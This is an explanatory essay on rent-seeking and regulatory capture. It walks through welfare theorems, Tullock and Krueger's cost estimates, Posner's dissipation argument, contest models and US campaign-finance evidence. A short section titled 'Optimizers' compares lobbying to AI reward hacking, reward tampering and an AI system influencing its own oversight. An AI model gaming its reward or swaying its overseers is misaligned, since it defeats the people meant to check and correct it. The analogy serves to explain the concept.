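# Rent-seeking and regulatory capture as optimizers rewriting their own rules

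## What does market efficiency assume about the rules?

Rent-seeking is spending resources to obtain income through law, regulation or privilege without producing anything more. A steelmaker that pays lobbyists to win a tariff on foreign steel is a typical case. Regulatory capture is a related condition, in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. The economist Gordon Tullock described the costs of rent-seeking in 1967, and Anne Krueger gave it its name in 1974. More recently, artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers have found a similar problem, in which an AI system that learns by raising a score can sometimes raise it by altering the process that produces the score.

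Both problems arise when a theory treats the rules as fixed but participants can change them. In economics, that theory is the first welfare theorem, which formalizes the old claim that competitive markets use resources well.

### The theorem

An allocation specifies who consumes what and which firm produces what. It is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. According to the first welfare theorem, any allocation at which markets settle is Pareto efficient if there is a market for every good and no buyer or seller is large enough to move prices. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, considers this a very strong result because its assumptions are so weak. The historian of economics Mark Blaug (2007) lists the usual exceptions as externalities (costs or benefits that fall on bystanders), public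 goods, economies of scale and imperfect information.

The proof shows where the rules matter. Suppose a rival allocation would make one person better off and nobody worse off. That person's new bundle of goods must cost more than the old one at market prices, or they would have bought it already. For much the same reason, nobody else's new bundle can cost less than their old one. So the rival allocation as a whole is worth more at market prices. But the extra goods have to come from firms, and each firm has already chosen the production plan that earns the most at those prices out of all those open to it. No other set of plans can be worth more, so the rival allocation is impossible.

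In symbols, let p stand for the market prices, x̂ and ŷ for what consumers buy and firms produce in the market allocation (each net of what they sell or use up), and x and y for the same things in the rival one. Then

Σ p·x > Σ p·x̂ = Σ p·ŷ ≥ Σ p·y

The rival allocation is feasible only if consumers' total purchases equal firms' total output. That would make the first and last terms equal, which is impossible, so the allocation is not feasible and the proof is complete.

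The phrase "open to it" matters because the last step compares the firm's chosen plan only with other plans on the same list, and that list is an assumption of the model.

### What the model holds fixed

Hammond describes each firm by its production set, which contains only the firm's technical possibilities. A car maker's production set includes turning a certain quantity of steel and labour into a thousand cars, turning a smaller quantity into five hundred, and doing nothing. Persuading a legislature to tax imported cars is not in the set, because it is not a way of turning inputs into outputs. Hal Varian's standard graduate textbook similarly defines firms as technologically feasible combinations of inputs and outputs. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) takes this textbook as representative.

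The lecture notes *General Equilibrium and Welfare Properties* define an entire economy by what each consumer can consume and prefers, each firm's production set (the production plans available to it), what each consumer owns at the start, and each consumer's share of each firm's profits. Property rights appear only as a list of who owns what. Contract law does not appear, because everyone in the model keeps their promises to pay. A safety regulation could enter only by shrinking a firm's production set. A ban on lead paint, for example, would remove every plan that produces lead paint, and the firm would then choose the best of the remaining plans.

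Hammond's basic model has no government. When he adds taxes and transfers, he makes them lump sums, amounts that do not depend on what a person buys or sells and so give nobody a reason to trade differently. Most real taxes are not lump sums. Whether or not a tax is a lump sum, it is set outside the model, and no firm in the model can affect it.

Initial ownership is an input, so an outcome can be efficient even when that ownership is very bad. Hammond's example is a dictator who consumes everything beyond the minimum that keeps his slaves alive. This arrangement is Pareto efficient as long as no change could help the dictator or a slave without harming someone else. By the second welfare theorem, which requires stricter conditions, markets can reach any Pareto efficient allocation after a suitable redistribution of property. But whoever carries out the redistribution stands outside the market,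 and the theorem doesn't cover how they choose or who tries to influence them.

The theorem therefore treats firms as taking the rules as given, just as they take prices as given. Textbooks discuss price-taking as an explicit condition, but rule-taking is easy to miss because it follows from what the model leaves out.

### Why economists left the rules out

Economists had respectable reasons for separating the economy from politics. According to Skaperdas (2003), in *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus*, they chose this method because the world is complicated and they hoped to analyse the economy better by setting politics aside. Someone would later have to recombine the two, but it was never clear who. The economist Abba Lerner was more confident about the separation, writing that "An economic transaction is a solved political problem". Bowles and Gintis (2014), in *Contested exchange*,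 quote this line as an example of how artificially the standard model treats conflicts of interest.

The assumption is also close to true for many firms, since a bakery cannot rewrite the tax code. Zingales, a critic of the standard theory, accepts that treating a firm as little more than a bundle of contracts between individuals may be a reasonable approximation for small companies, but he argues that it does not describe giant ones. His historical example is the East India Company, which the English Crown chartered in 1600 with a monopoly meant to last 15 years. When Parliament later admitted a competitor, some of the Company's stockholders bought enough of the rival's shares to force a merger. The Company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million and got its monopoly back. It lobbied and paid bribes each time the monopoly came up for renewal, and it kept the last part, the tea trade, until 1833.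 A model that described the Company only by the ways it could ship tea would have left out most of what made it profitable.

Someone also has to supply the rules. *Governance Institutions and Economic Activity* (Dixit, 2009) lists three things a market economy needs to work well: secure property rights, enforcement of contracts, and collective action to provide public goods and control public harms. Governments supply much of this and private associations supply some, but Dixit stresses that both do it imperfectly. Officials extort bribes for licences and change regulations without warning. Other people can lobby, pay or threaten those who make and enforce the rules, and the question is how much this affects the theorem's conclusion.

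Skaperdas works through an extreme case in which Robinson can produce fish, Xena can produce coconuts, and they start with equal resources. If property is secure, they trade, and whoever holds the good that adds more to their joint well-being at the margin ends up better off. Skaperdas then lets each of them put part of their resources into guns, which produce no food but determine how the two divide it. Both now produce less food. The order of their rewards also reverses, because the more productive person gives up more output for each gun, and so makes fewer guns and receives the smaller share.

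This is a two-person model of violence, and lobbying is much milder. Skaperdas thinks modern states did well to move such contests from the battlefield into courts and parliaments. The model is still relevant to lobbying because it shows that two conclusions people often draw from market theory depend on nobody having the option of taking from others. These are that self-interest leads to efficient production and that higher pay reflects higher productivity.

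### A machine or a tariff

A hypothetical manufacturer has 1 million to spend. It can buy a machine, which will return 1.2 million, or pay for a campaign to persuade the government to put a tariff on competing imports. The campaign will return 3 million in extra profit and cost the firm's buyers 4 million in higher prices and forgone purchases. For simplicity, the example assumes that the machine leaves buyers no better or worse off, that the tariff keeps out all competing imports (so the government collects no revenue from it), and that the campaign uses up 1 million worth of people's working time.

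| | Firm's gain | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | +0.2 million | 0 | +0.2 million |
| Tariff campaign | +2 million | −4 million | −2 million |

A firm that wants the highest profit picks the campaign, because it earns ten times as much as the machine and the firm doesn't count the buyers' 4 million. If the government grants the tariff with probability q, the campaign's expected return is 3q million. That beats the machine whenever q is above 0.4, so the campaign may be the better choice even when it is more likely to fail than succeed.

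Of the 4 million that buyers lose, 3 million goes to the firm. The other million is deadweight loss, which goes to nobody, because the tariff prevents purchases that would have been worth making. The second million in the total is the cost of the campaign, which economists took surprisingly long to count.

The first welfare theorem doesn't help evaluate the firm's choice between buying a machine and campaigning for a tariff, because it compares the machine only with other machines. It also doesn't show that the market is efficient once the tariff is in force. Its proof requires everyone to face the same prices, and the tariff makes domestic buyers and foreign sellers face different ones. If the campaign had instead won the firm a piece of property, such as a fishing ground that used to belong to a village, the market would count as efficient under the theorem both before and after the transfer,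 each time relative to the current owners. What the firm spent to get the property would not affect either result.

Some of the example's assumptions favor the campaign. A firm with good access to credit would borrow and do both, so the tariff need not crowd out the machine, and the three-to-one return is made up. ProMarket, a publication on competition and political economy, reports that some scholars think firms spend too little on politics for it to matter much, and that in a healthy democracy opposing interests may balance each other anyway. If they are right, the fixed-rules assumption does little harm in practice. But low spending alone is weak evidence for that, because a campaign becomes more attractive the less it costs relative to its prize. In the example, spending 1 million takes 4 million from buyers.

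### Two ways to profit

The firm's 3 million is an economic rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. Penn State's *Rent-Seeking and Regulatory Capture* defines it as a return greater than the one required to bring the resource into use. If a taxi driver would work for 20 an hour but earns 35 because the city limits the number of licences, 15 of that is rent. The manufacturer would have kept its factory open without the tariff, so all of its extra profit is rent.

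Rents are not bad in themselves. A firm that designs a better product can charge more than it needs to stay in business until others catch up, and Zingales points out that the expectation of such temporary advantages drives much innovation. The Mercatus Center's encyclopedia entry *Rent Seeking* distinguishes what economists call profit-seeking, in which firms compete for this extra income in a market and create value for others along the way, from rent-seeking, in which they compete for it in politics and put their effort into transferring existing wealth.

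A firm can therefore profit by producing under the rules or by changing them. This distinction is clear enough, but it does not exactly match the one between useful and wasteful activity. A firm that campaigns for faster commercial courts, or against a pointless import ban, is seeking a rule change that could leave nearly everyone better off. Rent-seeking refers to campaigns that add nothing to what is produced. Supporters and opponents often disagree about whether a given campaign fits that description. A manufacturer seeking a tariff, for example, will argue that it protects skilled jobs.

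Late in his chapter, Hammond mentions that markets also encourage people to avoid taxes and get around prohibitions. This is a middle course between obeying a rule and having it rewritten, because the rule stays in place.

### Optimizers

The manufacturer ranked its options by return and took the top one, which required no malice and little thought about the buyers. Here, an optimizer is any process that searches for or selects whatever scores highest on some measure, with or without a mind. A manager who compares two forecasts fits the definition. So does an industry in which unprofitable firms close, even though nobody does the selecting. If the firms that happen to lobby survive more often, lobbying will spread even if no one works out why it is profitable. AI training also fits, because a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the system in whatever direction raises its score. The rule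 or program that turns the system's behaviour into that score is called the reward function.

Reward hacking is scoring well on the reward function as it stands, in ways its designers did not want. It resembles using a tax loophole. Reward tampering is raising the score by altering the reward function itself, its inputs or the feedback that shapes it, and its closest counterpart is campaigning for a tariff. Oversight is the people, tests, monitors and laws that check an AI system and can correct or stop it. A system that could influence its own oversight would be in roughly the same position as a firm that can sway its regulator.

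Firms and AI systems resemble each other here, but their differences may matter more. For example, lobbyists know what they are doing, and what they do is usually legal. Still, the standard mathematics of training by reward has the same omission as the welfare theorem, because it takes the reward function as given and identifies only which behaviour scores best under it.

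## Why can a legal privilege cost more than the distortion it causes?

The manufacturer's tariff campaign used up 1 million worth of working time, and the tariff prevented another 1 million in worthwhile purchases. Until the late 1960s, economists who measured the harm from tariffs and monopolies generally counted only the prevented purchases. Their figures for this deadweight loss were so small that some younger economists began to doubt whether monopoly mattered.

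### A tenth of one per cent

The best-known estimate of the distortion is in Arnold Harberger's 1954 paper *Monopoly and Resource Allocation*. Harberger reasoned that if capital and labour were in the right places, every industry would earn about the same return on its capital, so an industry with an unusually high return must be charging too much and producing too little. He used the average profit rates of 73 American manufacturing industries for 1924 to 1928 to work out how far each industry's prices were from the level that would give it an average return. Assuming also that a 1 per cent price cut would raise sales by about 1 per cent, he estimated that correcting all the prices would have made consumers better off by 59 million dollars a year, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of national income.

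Harberger had tried to make his estimate large. Some companies listed patents and goodwill as assets, which made their profit rates look lower than they were, but correcting for this raised the estimate only to 81 million. He then assumed that a third of all manufacturing profits came from monopoly, which he considered implausibly high, and the loss was still no more than a thirteenth of 1 per cent. He wrote that he "was amazed at this result."

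Other economists got similar answers. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, reprints seven estimates for monopolies and tariffs that Harvey Leibenstein collected in 1966, which range from under 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent of national product. Leibenstein thought the real harm came from firms that faced little competition and let their costs rise. Tullock doubted this, since an owner can spend an extra dollar of profit whether or not the firm has rivals. Schmitz (2012), in *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*, reports on newer research into a related idea, that the costs may arise within industries instead of from the allocation of resources between them.

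Harberger's method also had problems. Cowling and Mueller (1978), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly Power*, point out that he compared each industry's profit rate with the average, which already includes some monopoly profit. If every industry were equally monopolized, his method would find no loss. They also report that David Kamerschen, who kept most of the method but assumed that buyers respond more strongly to price, got losses as high as 6 per cent. Tullock's objection, however, would apply even if Harberger had measured the deadweight loss perfectly.

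### The burglar's tools

Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted by Springer in 2008) opens with a warning from the economist Robert Mundell. Unless someone re-examined the tools behind the tiny estimates of these welfare costs, Mundell wrote, "someone will inevitably draw the conclusion that economics has ceased to be important." Tullock re-examined them by comparing tariffs and monopolies with theft.

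Suppose a burglar takes 1,000 from a house. The victim is 1,000 poorer and the burglar 1,000 richer, so the transfer itself destroys nothing. But the burglar also bought a crowbar and spent several nights watching the street, and could have used that money and time to make something. Cowen and Tabarrok, in *The Opportunity Costs of Rent Seeking*, write the cost to society as

C − C + L = L

where C is the value of the stolen goods and L is the value of what the burglar put into stealing them. If anyone can take up burglary, people will do so until it pays no better than honest work, at which point L equals C. The value of the loot then measures the waste, even though the loot itself is only a transfer. The formula leaves out what householders spend on locks and alarms, which produce nothing either and which Tullock counted as well.

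Obtaining a monopoly works the same way. In Tullock's example, a firm could earn a monopoly profit of $100 if its rivals disappeared, and it spends $99 to get rid of them. Its accounts then show a profit of $1. Harberger inferred monopoly from high profits, so he would have missed most of this firm's monopoly. Tullock thought that spending to get and keep monopolies could explain why the measured losses were so low.

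Tullock had trouble publishing this argument. By his account, the *American Economic Review* rejected the paper as wrong, the *Journal of Political Economy* rejected it because the ideas were already well known, and the *Southern Economic Journal* also rejected it as wrong. The journal that finally published it had so few readers that he recalled no response. Krueger published essentially the same theory seven years later without citing him, and he assumed she had never seen his article.

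### A monopoly in numbers

Suppose that demand for a product is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number of units sold per year, and that each unit costs 20 to make. Under competition the price falls to 20 and buyers take 80 units. Now the government gives one firm the exclusive right to sell it. To sell an extra unit, the firm has to lower its price on all the others, so the extra revenue is only 100 − 2Q. The firm expands until that revenue equals the unit cost of 20, which happens at 40 units and a price of 60.

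Forty units that buyers value above their cost now go unmade. The value lost on them is the area of a triangle, ½ × 40 × 40 = 800, which economists call the Harberger triangle. The firm also earns 40 above cost on each of the 40 units it does sell, a total of 1,600. This economic rent is the Tullock rectangle.

Buyers' surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they do pay, falls from 3,200 to 800. How the firm got the monopoly determines what happens to its profit of 1,600.

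| | Competition | Monopoly, rent free to obtain | Monopoly, rent used up in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' surplus | 3,200 | 800 | 800 |
| Sellers' gain after contest costs | 0 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Total | 3,200 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Loss compared with competition | 0 | 800 | 2,400 |

If the firm gets the right without spending anything to get it, society loses only the triangle, 800. If rival firms spend a total of 1,600 competing for it, society also loses the rectangle, and the total loss equals what the buyers lost. Rent dissipation is the share of a rent's value that contestants use up in competing for it. If that share is d, society loses 800 + 1,600d. The value of d depends on the form of the contest and on how much firms actually spend.

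The rectangle matters even more when the price increase is small. If the firm could charge only 30, it would sell 70 units. The triangle would be 50 and the rectangle 700, fourteen times as large. The triangle shrinks roughly with the square of the price increase, which is one reason Harberger's modest price differences produced almost no loss. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1975, calculates that a triangle of 0.1 per cent of national product on Harberger's assumptions corresponds to a rectangle of about 3.3 per cent. Posner doesn't accept this figure because he thinks, for the same reason as Tullock, that profit rates are the wrong place to look for monopoly.

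Posner also concludes that a monopoly able to charge each buyer exactly what the product is worth to them can cause a larger loss than an ordinary monopoly, which reverses the usual ranking. The firm in this example would sell all 80 units, so there would be no triangle and, by the traditional analysis, no loss. But its rent would be 3,200, and all of that would be lost if competition for the privilege used it up.

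### Idle factories

Krueger came to the subject through practical experience. According to Conversable Economist's *A Conversation with Anne Krueger* (2024), she spent summers in the late 1960s and early 1970s in countries such as Turkey, South Korea and India, often on American aid projects, and talked with business people there. Many governments at the time limited imports by issuing licences. A licence was worth money because its holder could buy at the low world price and sell at the high domestic one. How people competed for licences depended on how the government handed them out.

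Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), starts with licences for materials that factories need, which governments often allotted in proportion to each factory's capacity. An owner whose machines stood idle for lack of imported steel could still profit from building more capacity, because it brought more steel. But the total amount of steel was fixed. If every owner doubled their plant, each would get the same steel as before and have far more idle machinery. Krueger's reasoning also implies that the more efficient firms in an industry would have more idle capacity, since each licence was worth more to them.

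Other ways of allotting licences led to other kinds of waste. When a government divided consumer imports among all the merchants who applied, too many merchants went into business, each too small to be efficient. When officials decided case by case, firms moved to the capital, travelled to see the officials, bribed them, or hired their relatives.

The owners of idle factories took the licensing rule as given and did what it rewarded, which in AI terms is closer to reward hacking than to reward tampering. The same is true of Turkish exporters who, according to Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*, shipped stones, dumped them overboard and collected export subsidies. Firms that bribed or hired officials were influencing the people who applied the rule, which is closer to tampering, but Krueger's argument about cost covers both kinds of behavior.

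Her model has one kind of labour, which can farm, distribute imports or seek licences. Suppose 100 distributors each earn 30 because licences limit their number, while farmers earn 10. People leave farming to try for licences until the average income of distributors and licence seekers together falls to 10. The distributors earn 3,000 in all, so this happens when 300 people share it, 100 distributing imports and 200 only seeking licences. The rent is the extra 20 that each distributor earns, or 2,000 in total. That is exactly what the 200 licence seekers would have produced on farms. In general, if M is the quantity of imports, r the rent per unit, A′ the farm wage and L_R the number of licence seekers, then

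rM = A′ × L_R

An economist who can't observe licence seeking can still estimate its cost from the value of the licences. Farm wages would change somewhat if many people went back to farming, so the licences' value slightly overstates the lost output.

### India and Turkey

Krueger's two estimates measure different things. The Indian estimate, for 1964, covers rents from several sources, including import licences, price controls on goods such as steel and cement, rationed credit and the railways. These rents total 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 per cent of national income. Import licences account for 10.3 billion of this, about 5 per cent of national income.

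Krueger's estimate for Turkey in 1968 covers only import licences. In a sample of about a tenth of imports, goods that cost 547 million lira abroad cost 1,443 million after duties and charges, and wholesalers sold them for 3,568 million. After a normal wholesale markup of 50 per cent, 1,404 million remained as the value of the licences, about two and a half times what the goods cost abroad. Imports were 6 per cent of national income, so Krueger put the licence rents at about 15 per cent of gross national product (GNP).

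Krueger's figures of 7.3 and 15 per cent measure rents, which equal waste only if competition uses them up completely. She says so, presenting them as deadweight loss "if one believes that there is competition for the rents". She shows many ways in which people could compete, and argues that it would be surprising if they didn't compete for such large prizes, but she doesn't measure how much they spent. Where a minister simply gave a licence to a cousin, the rent may have cost very little to obtain. The figures are therefore upper bounds on the waste from competing for rents, apart from any rents she missed. The Indian figure probably understates the rents, since she left out investment licences for lack of data and valued import licences at 75 per cent of the value of imports, although a government committee had put them at 100 to 500 per cent of their face value. Both figures also exclude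 the ordinary deadweight loss from having fewer imports.

A government can avoid the waste by giving all the licences to one importer, but this openly favours one person. Letting everyone compete looks fairer but wastes more resources.

### When does competition use up the whole rent?

Posner makes two assumptions under which the whole rectangle becomes a cost. The first is that anyone can try to become the monopolist, so firms keep spending until their expected profit is zero. If ten firms each have an equal chance at a monopoly worth $1 million, and they care only about the average outcome, each will spend $100,000. The winner appears to have made $900,000, but the ten firms together have spent the full $1 million. This would also explain why the cost is hard to see, since most of it goes to failed campaigns.

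The second assumption is that firms can buy any quantity of the resources they use to get a monopoly at a constant price. Suppose instead that only one former minister can get a firm a meeting, and that she charges 1,000 for work she would have done for 200. Only 200 of that is a cost to society, and the other 800 is a rent to the former minister. Posner acknowledges the general point and thinks it rarely matters, but it matters more when good connections are scarcer.

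With these assumptions, Posner estimates that monopoly prices in regulated industries cost 1.7 per cent of GNP, against 0.6 per cent for manufacturing and mining. Regulated industries such as transport, banking and medicine produced about 17 per cent of GNP. He assumes that regulators kept prices up in markets producing half of this, and that the cost there averaged 20.4 per cent of revenue. He expects regulation to do more damage because antitrust law punishes firms that fix prices among themselves, whereas a regulator can keep competitors out and enforce the prices.

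These numbers are rough, and at least one in the working paper seems to be wrong. Posner reports that regulation raised air fares 66 per cent above the competitive level and cost 20 per cent of airlines' revenue. But if a ticket that should cost 100 sells for 166, the markup alone, which is the rectangle, is 40 per cent of revenue. He calculates that the triangle is half as large as the rectangle, so 20 per cent is the triangle alone and the total should be about 60 per cent. His estimate for regulation would then be too low on his own assumptions. However, full dissipation is a strong assumption, and Posner defends it mainly as standard economics, "pending better evidence than we have".

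### Spending that is not all waste

Bribery can waste resources even though the official gains what the firm loses. If officials collect the whole rent in the monopoly example and nobody spends anything else, the loss goes back to 800. But Krueger and Posner both argue that bribes make the official's job more valuable, so people compete for it. They may get degrees they wouldn't otherwise want, or stay unemployed while they wait for a post. How much of the bribe this competition uses up is an empirical question that neither of them answers. In *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption* (2018), political insiders can also collect revenue by threatening to restrict permits or offering to loosen access to them. This gives them a reason to create more restrictions, each with its own deadweight-loss triangle.

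A government can also collect the rent openly. American regulators used to award television licences in hearings, where each applicant spent money trying to show that it would serve the public best. Posner supports auctioning the licences instead, because an auction would replace most of the spending on hearings, such as lawyers' time, with a payment that the public could use.

Some of the spending also produces something useful. A company opposing a limit on a chemical may tell the regulator that no laboratory can measure such small amounts, which the regulator may need to know. If the 1,600 spent in the monopoly example gave officials information worth 300, the loss would be 2,100 instead of 2,400. In a similar example from Posner, airlines that could not compete on price competed on service. The better service was worth something to passengers, but less than it cost, since otherwise the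 airlines would have offered it without price controls.

In other cases the loss could be larger than the rents. Cowen and Tabarrok note that when one burglar becomes a plumber, the price of plumbing hardly changes, and customers pay him about what his work is worth to them. If thousands of burglars did so, plumbing would become cheaper and customers would gain as well. An economy in which a great many people seek rents loses this gain in addition to the rents.

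The most basic objection is that breaking or evading a bad rule may do good. In 1982, the trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati introduced a broader term, "directly unproductive, profit-seeking" activities, for ways of making money that produce no goods or services, such as lobbying for a tariff or smuggling goods past it. Cowen and Tabarrok report his argument that these activities can raise welfare when they draw resources away from harmful uses. For example, if a tariff has already pulled too many workers into a protected industry, the country may lose nothing when some of them leave to become lobbyists.

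The monopoly example shows how this can happen with smuggling. Suppose a smuggler sells ten units to people who would not pay the monopolist's price of 60, and the monopolist's own sales do not change. The buyers value the ten units at 550 in total. Making the units costs 200 and hiding them costs another 100. The 100 is directly unproductive, but society is still 250 better off. If the smuggled units had only replaced ten of the monopolist's, the 100 would have been a pure loss.

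## How much do firms spend to change the rules, and why so little?

Society's loss in the monopoly example depends on d, the share of the 1,600 rent that firms use up in competing for it. Posner assumed that d is 1. In 1980 Tullock published a model for calculating d, which is often well below 1 when there are only a few contestants. Actual political spending appears to be far lower than even that model implies.

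### A raffle for the monopoly

Tullock treated the contest for a privilege as a raffle. In one version, included in *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), contestants buy as many tickets as they like, and the owner of the ticket drawn from a hat gets the prize. Someone who buys a quarter of the tickets has a one-in-four chance of winning, and nobody gets their money back. The draw stands for the decision of an official who responds to lobbying but also considers other things, so the biggest spender is most likely to win but can still lose.

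More generally, if contestant i spends x_i, their chance of winning is

p_i = x_i^r / Σ x_j^r

The exponent r measures how strongly spending affects the odds. In the raffle, r = 1, so a firm that spends twice as much as its only rival wins two times in three. With r = 2, it wins four times in five.

Each contestant chooses x_i to make p_i V − x_i as large as possible, where V is the value of the prize. They keep spending until one more unit raises their expected winnings by exactly one unit:

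V × r x_i^(r−1) × (Σ_{j≠i} x_j^r) / (Σ x_j^r)² = 1

If all n contestants are alike and spend the same amount x, this simplifies to

x = r(n−1)V/n², so total spending is nx = r(n−1)V/n

The share of the rent used up, d, is therefore r(n−1)/n. For the monopoly worth 1,600, with r = 1, the results are as follows.

| Contestants | Each spends | Total spending | d | Society's loss, including the 800 triangle |
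|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 800 | 0.5 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 300 | 1,200 | 0.75 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 144 | 1,440 | 0.9 | 2,240 |

As more firms enter, d approaches 1, which is Posner's result. Hartley and a co-author (2001) proved that total spending approaches the value of the prize in large contests even when contestants differ, if extra spending has diminishing effects and the first unit spent is not infinitely effective. The second condition fails when r is below 1. With r = 0.5, total spending never exceeds half the prize, however many firms enter.

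The formula also fails when r is above n/(n−1), which is 2 for two contestants. At r = 3 each firm would have to spend 1,200 for an even chance at 1,600, an expected loss of 400, so it would do better to stay out. Tullock took such cases to mean that contestants might spend more than the prize was worth. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that the formula doesn't describe an equilibrium there. Contestants vary their spending at random, and the total is never more than the prize on average, though it can be in a single contest. When the highest spender always wins, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1999), in *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calculate that this happens between 44 and 50 per cent of the time, depending on the number of players.

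People in laboratories behave roughly as the corrected theory predicts. Baye and colleagues discuss an experiment by Edward Millner and Michael Pratt in which pairs of people competed for an 8-dollar prize. With r = 1, the theory predicts that each person will spend 2 dollars. They spent 2.24 on average, so the pairs used up 56 per cent of the prize instead of 50. With r = 3, they used up 84 per cent, while the faulty formula predicts 150 per cent.

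### Tullock's puzzle

If firms behaved like the people in that experiment, they would spend more than half the value of every privilege trying to get it. In 1972, years before he published the model, Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaign spending was then about $200 million, while public spending and regulatory costs came to hundreds of billions.

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder compared campaign contributions in several industries with what the government paid or granted in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), and found that the gap was still there 30 years later.

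| Industry | Contributions in 2000 | Government support | Support per dollar given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts | about 10,000 |
| Crops | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | about 6,700 |
| Dairy | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion in price supports | about 770 |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies (1999) | about 50 |

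These ratios exaggerate the puzzle, because most of a defence contract pays for making weapons and only the excess is rent. But even if rent were just 1 per cent of the contracts, it would be about a hundred times what the industry gave. The table also omits lobbying, which is what firms pay people to make their case to officials. Including it narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Interest groups spent about 3 billion dollars on lobbying in 1997 and 1998, ten times what they gave through political action committees (PACs), the funds that companies and unions use to collect voluntary donations for candidates.

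Legal limits on donations don't explain why firms spend so little either. A PAC could give a candidate 10,000 dollars per election cycle, but the average contribution was 1,700 dollars, and only 4 per cent of contributions were at or near the limit. Forty per cent of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC.

In the contest model, spending can be this low if money has little effect on the odds of winning, if one side faces little opposition, or if the prize is worth less to the contestants than it appears. Economists have proposed explanations of all three kinds.

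### A thousand buyers with 2.40 each

In the raffle, firms compete for a monopoly that the government is going to give to somebody. But tariffs and subsidies often go to a whole industry or to nobody, and the natural opponents are the people who would pay. Suppose an industry that acts as one would gain 1,600 from a privilege, and each of its 1,000 buyers would lose 2.40. The buyers would lose 2,400 in total, so one might expect them to win more often than not.

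The buyers would outspend the industry if they also acted as one. If one side has A at stake, the other has B, and r = 1, each side spends in proportion to its stake. The first side wins with probability A/(A + B), and together they spend AB/(A + B), always less than the smaller stake. With 1,600 at stake for the industry and 2,400 for the buyers, the industry spends 384, the buyers spend 576, and the industry wins 40 per cent of the time.

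But each buyer has only 2.40 of the 2,400 at stake. A buyer who contributes to the campaign pays the full cost of the contribution, while nearly all the benefit goes to the other 999. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups with small individual stakes tend not to organize because members can free-ride, benefiting from the group's efforts without helping. In the model, a buyer stops contributing once the others have spent as much as one buyer would spend alone to protect 2.40. The buyers together therefore spend no more than one of them would alone, and B is 2.40 instead of 2,400.

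| | Industry spends | Buyers spend in total | Industry's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides organized | 384 | 576 | 40% |
| Only the industry organized | 2.39 | 0.004 | 99.85% |
| Neither organized (ten equal firms) | 2.33 | 0.03 | 98.5% |

The industry spends about 2.40 and is almost certain to gain 1,600. It doesn't spend more because doubling its spending would raise its chance of winning only from 99.85 to 99.93 per cent, which is worth 1.20 to it and costs 2.39. Free-riding within the industry makes little difference, because ten firms would still have 160 each at stake, compared with 2.40 for a buyer.

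Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an official estimate that the American sugar programme transferred 1.1 billion dollars a year from consumers to sugar producers and processors around 1990, or between four and five dollars per American. The industry made 192,000 dollars in political contributions in 1985, when the subsidy came up for renewal.

When the losers don't organize, society loses little more than the deadweight-loss triangle, about 802, but the buyers still lose 2,400. Low spending therefore makes rent-seeking less wasteful but not rarer, and it doesn't protect the buyers.

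Free-riding can't be the whole explanation. When several firms want the same exclusive licence, the winner keeps the whole prize, so none of them can free-ride, and each faces rivals as motivated as itself. Some opponents of the sugar subsidy are also large and well organized. A soft drink company buys far more sugar than any household, so it has good reason to lobby.

### Promises, prices and beliefs

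A firm also can't be sure of getting what it pays for. No court would enforce a politician's promise to vote for a tariff in return for a donation, and a later legislature can repeal the tariff. If two contestants think there is only a one-in-four chance that the government will grant the privilege and keep it in place, the 1,600 is worth 400 to each of them, and they would spend 200 between them instead of 800. Dairy producers have had this problem since 1996, because their subsidies need renewing every year.

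Firms may also spend little because politicians sell influence cheaply, though Ansolabehere (2013), in *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?*, finds this hard to believe. If influence were cheap, most large companies would be buying it, and many don't give anything. The paper describes an extreme case in which many politicians compete for one firm's support, so the firm can get a great deal for a small contribution. At the opposite extreme, politicians receive large sums and do nothing in return, for example by threatening firms with regulation or hostile hearings unless they contribute.

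A simpler possibility is that contributions have little effect. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 articles on whether PAC money changes votes in Congress. In three out of four instances, the money had no statistically significant effect or was associated with less support. They also analysed how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, from 1978 to 1994. An extra 60,000 dollars from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed the score by more than 30. When they compared the same legislator in different years, the effect of money disappeared.

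The comparison across years matters because interest groups give to legislators who already agree with them, so donations and votes may be correlated even if donations don't change votes. This casts some doubt on an estimate by the economist Thomas Stratmann, which implied that a 3,000-dollar contribution made a vote for the sugar subsidy almost certain and that the subsidy would have failed by 203 votes to 210 without the industry's money. But most bills never reach a vote, so studies of voting would miss any effect donations have on which bills get that far or what they contain.

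Donations seem to buy few votes, and Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most donors give for much the same reasons people give to charity: they care about the cause, they enjoy taking part, or a friend asked them. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion that candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections, and the average donor gave $115. Executives at 12 large corporations gave about 0.05 per cent of their pay, close to the 0.04 per cent of national income that went to campaigns overall. In elections for state governors from 1976 to 2000, campaign spending rose roughly in line with personal income. If donors were mainly competing for public money, campaign spending should also have risen with government spending, but government spending had no separate effect.

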